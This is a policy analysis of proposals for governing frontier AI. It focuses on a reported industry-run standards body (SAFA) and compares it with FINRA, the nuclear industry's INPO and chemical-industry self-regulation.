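The network's 2025 joint exercise on AI agents suggests how its members might share work. Singapore's institute led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led those for cybersecurity. The members mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests consistently, including across nine languages, so they put little weight on the models' scores. That experience would help them write common rules or find a neutral expert in a third country. The network has announced no plan to hold labs' secrets or settle their disputes, and a leak would be harder to trace if ten governments had the material.

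The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 2026, focuses more on warnings. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They also promised outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so Google, for example, has not promised under the Call to alert the others if one of its models causes a serious incident.

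## An industry standards authority as broker

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to write common safety rules themselves, without a government in charge. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch.

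### From Hassabis's proposal to an industry plan

The idea began as something closer to a regulator. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Labs would submit new models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Labs would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process was shown to work, they would have to go through it before releasing a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. If the tests found major risks, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development (Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026)).

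Several of Hassabis's rivals, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, praised his proposal (Peers, *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). Within days the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

The federal version stalled over the summer, when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account by 李 of The Information's reporting, attributes this to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. It also says the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. The three companies had been meeting as a working group since July and continued without a federal partner.

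Although the talks continued, this changed the plan significantly. Hassabis's body would eventually have been able to keep a model off the US market, whereas an industry-run body can do only what its members allow.

The White House has since encouraged the industry to organise itself. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company signed a voluntary accord on AI safety on 29 September. Among other things, the accord encourages them to meet regularly to set standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, expects the White House task force under Jay Clayton to give the companies "an implicit green light" for a self-regulatory body. Clayton oversaw such a body when he chaired the Securities and Exchange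 Commission (SEC).

The task force discussed no new rules at its first official meeting in October. But it plans its own system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If SAFA also writes incident rules, a lab might have to report the same jailbreak twice under different definitions.

### What the companies have confirmed

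Most of what the public knows about SAFA comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously:

| Point | Who said it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a standards body | OpenAI, on 15 September |
| The idea comes from Hassabis's proposal, which used FINRA as its model | OpenAI and Hassabis |
| The body's name, launch date and independence from government | Unnamed sources |
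| Its functions | Unnamed sources |
| Candidates for its top jobs | Unnamed sources |
| The reasons the federal version stalled | Unnamed sources |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) covers OpenAI's statement. 新浪网's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane had also confirmed that the companies' safety talks included a possible standards body.

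According to the unnamed sources, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, certify independent auditors, and work out how labs should carry out safety promises they have already made voluntarily. The last function could matter a lot, because a promise to test models "thoroughly" means little until someone defines "thoroughly".

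The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up with increasingly complex models and wanted to supplement the government's tests. Nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

Membership was also undecided. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. The working group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, although their models could qualify later. Stan notes that reports on the plan did not describe any enforcement powers.

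The names under discussion suggest how independent the founders want the authority to be. They include former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and two former White House technology officials, Arati Prabhakar and Sriram Krishnan. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who heads METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The working group had not formally approached everyone on the list.

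Both scientists know the subject well, but each would bring a conflict of interest. METR would be an obvious candidate for certification as an auditor, so Barnes could end up advising the body that certifies her own organisation. Christiano would have to stay out of any decision about OpenAI, one of only three founding companies.

### How SAFA would differ from the Forum

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Forum, so it is reasonable to ask why they need another organisation.

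| | The Forum | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Share threat information and develop good practice | Set common standards for testing, reporting and auditing |
| Companies | Six member firms | Three founders; wider membership undecided |
| Power over members | Sets conditions for joining, but does not publicly grade members | Undecided |
| Role in outside reviews | Publishes advice on how to run them | Would certify the auditors |
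| Testing of models | Leaves it to labs and outside assessors | Undecided |

The biggest addition would be certifying auditors, which the Forum has listed as unfinished work. If two labs want an outside review today, each has to check that the reviewers are competent, can protect its secrets and have no ties to the other lab. SAFA could do much of this checking in advance through certification. It could also withdraw certificates, which would give it power over auditors even if it had little over labs.

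With both organisations in place, the Forum could keep passing warnings between labs while SAFA decided what a lab must do after receiving one. For example, the Forum's severity scale helps assessors grade a jailbreak, and a SAFA standard could set a repair deadline for each grade. The Forum might find it harder to set such deadlines itself because it deliberately keeps its sharing channel separate from mandatory reporting.

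According to 李, one person who had worked with the Forum was less hopeful, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to respond to public worry without necessarily solving the problem. The Forum's unfulfilled promise of an outside advisory board partly supports that view.

SAFA would also fill only part of a broker's role. In the hypothetical review of lab A's training method, SAFA's standards could guarantee the reviewers access to the training records, and lab B could pick a certified auditor. But no published account describes SAFA holding rival labs' material or ruling on a dispute between them.

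### What FINRA owes to federal law

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. It also runs an arbitration service, which member firms must use for most business disputes with each other. FINRA can suspend a firm that loses and doesn't pay the award.

Federal law generally requires a firm that trades securities with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion would end most of its business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and a firm that still objects can go to court.

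A 2011 case shows how much the fines depend on compulsory membership. FINRA's predecessor had expelled a small brokerage firm and fined it and its owner $1 million. They did not pay, and a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA had no authority to sue for the money. Most firms pay because they want to stay in business, but the threat of expulsion was useless against a firm that had already been expelled.

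In 2024 another appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges were concerned about a private organisation using what amounts to government power without supervision. A future law that made SAFA membership compulsory would therefore need to name an agency to supervise it.

Without such a law, SAFA would have to rely on contracts:

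| FINRA's power | What SAFA could do without federal backing |
|---|---|
| Firms must join | Labs could join voluntarily and leave |
| Fines, backed by suspension | Keep a deposit or sue under the membership contract |
| Expulsion from the brokerage business | Withdraw a seal of approval while the lab keeps selling its model |
| Inspections | Inspect what the contract allows |
| Compulsory arbitration | Run arbitration that members have agreed to in advance |
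| Appeal to the SEC | Offer an appeal to an outside panel |

Arbitration is the function of SAFA that depends least on federal backing. If labs had agreed to arbitrate, courts would enforce an award between them even with no regulator behind SAFA. By putting an arbitration clause in its membership terms, SAFA could therefore arbitrate disputes between labs, a part of a broker's job that nobody currently does for them. The clause would need to cover disputes that began while a lab was a member, or the lab could escape a ruling against it by resigning.

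Discipline would be much weaker, because a lab ordered to withdraw its model could leave SAFA and keep selling the model. Customers might care about the missing seal, especially banks and hospitals that have to justify their suppliers to regulators. But the threat of losing the seal would work only once the seal had become valuable.

SAFA could not safely make up for this by organising a boycott. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer without telling him why. The Supreme Court held that the exchange broke antitrust law, because its duty to regulate its members did not justify denying him notice and a hearing. If SAFA asked Google to stop renting computers to an AI company that had failed an assessment, the company could bring a similar case. A slowdown coordinated by SAFA would also carry the same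 high antitrust risk as any other joint delay between labs.

American chemical manufacturers launched a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. In a 2000 study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. At the time the programme had no outside checks and did not expel companies that fell short, so a poor performer could join and benefit from the programme's reputation without improving.

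### How nuclear operators review each other

The US nuclear industry has a closer equivalent to cross-lab safety review. Its utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. They had learned that one company's mistake could turn the public against all of them.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who spend roughly two weeks watching operators work, reading records and interviewing people. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the report confidential, but its president discusses the ratings with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant does badly has to face peers whose companies would suffer if that plant had an accident.

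The utilities also jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires them to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when it sets premiums. A poor rating therefore costs a utility money even though INPO cannot fine it. Federal law also gives utilities a financial stake in each other's safety. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, and their share can exceed $150 million per reactor.

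INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. In 1987 the NRC closed Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had pressed the owner to improve for years with little success, according to *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute. After the shutdown, INPO sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the company had seen the regulator close its plant.

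US reactors have improved substantially since INPO began. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by around 2000. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002.

It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and from the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition. In a 2012 study, Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked the market changes and the mergers that followed to a 10% improvement in reactors' operating performance. The oversight system that includes INPO has also missed serious problems. Neither INPO nor the NRC caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel.

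INPO's confidentiality has held up fairly well. It voluntarily shares some reports with the NRC, and a campaign group sued to obtain them under public-records law. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the NRC keep them secret. AI labs would find this encouraging, although the public still cannot see how INPO grades individual plants.

AI labs could copy INPO's visiting teams more easily than the incentives that utilities had. When INPO started, most utilities had regional monopolies, so an engineer from Georgia who learned how a plant in Ohio trained its operators could not use that knowledge to take the plant's customers, whereas an OpenAI researcher who learned how Anthropic trains its models could use it to take customers from Anthropic. INPO survived when electricity markets became competitive, but by then it had built trust over twenty years, and power plants all sell the same product.

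Insurance might be easier to reproduce. If an insurer charged a lab $30 million a year with a good safety rating and $50 million with a bad one, the bad rating would cost the lab an extra $20 million a year. But the law requires reactor owners to carry insurance, and a rich lab could go without it.

### The argument over self-regulation

Supporters of an industry body argue that it would have better experts than a government could hire. Hassabis wrote that the body would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to attract top technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. The Council on Foreign Relations' July article raises many doubts about his plan but accepts that people with these skills have increasingly moved to private companies. CAISI's small budget and frequent changes of director strengthen the argument.

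An industry body could also move faster than Congress, and its standards would be easier to revise than a law when the models changed. The labs took four months to get from Anthropic's draft severity scale to the Forum's version. However, they found it easy to agree on that scale because it did not require any of them to do anything.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems but lack an independent check on them. This is a good argument for certified auditors, but it supports SAFA only if SAFA is independent of both the labs and the president.

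Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, thinks an industry standards authority would not be neutral. He accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Cohere competes with all three founders, so Gomez has a commercial reason to resist their rules, and they have one to write them. Bill Gates, who does not share Cohere's stake in the outcome, has similarly said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

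The labs could shape the standard in their favour without acting in bad faith. Suppose SAFA required filters that run on the developer's servers, because that is how Google, OpenAI and Anthropic protect their models. A developer that publishes its weights could never comply, since its users run the model on their own computers and can remove any filter. Open models do carry a particular risk, because a developer cannot recall one after release. A fair standard would measure how much harm someone can do with the model, including after modifying it, and let each developer choose its defences.

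Cost is another barrier. A $5 million assessment would take 0.05% of yearly revenue from a lab that earns $10 billion, but 10% from a start-up that earns $50 million. SAFA could reduce this problem by assessing only models above a certain level of ability, as its planners seem to intend, so a small company would pay only if it built a model that powerful. But the founders would still choose the level. If they set it just above the best open models, those models would go unchecked while the founders advertised their own as the only certified ones.

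To prevent capture by industry, the July article, two of whose authors are former senior AI officials at US agencies, mainly proposes splitting the work. Neutral funders would pay for the standards, with no money from AI companies. The industry would pay for shared testing tools, possibly through MLCommons, and separate organisations would carry out the evaluations. The article compares the alternative to this split with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose investments they graded and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

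FINRA's answer is a board with more public representatives than industry ones. The article warns that this safeguard can weaken over time as the public members develop their own conflicts of interest. Nguyen would also give SAFA-like bodies a second class of members, including banks, hospitals and public-interest groups, who could publicise any advice the labs rejected or take it to a government overseer.

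These reforms would make SAFA a more trustworthy broker, but the founders may not want all of them. Three labs that pay for a standards body will probably expect some say in its standards, and Meta has less reason to join a body that its competitors designed. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta stayed out and released a dangerous model, SAFA would have no contract with Meta to enforce.
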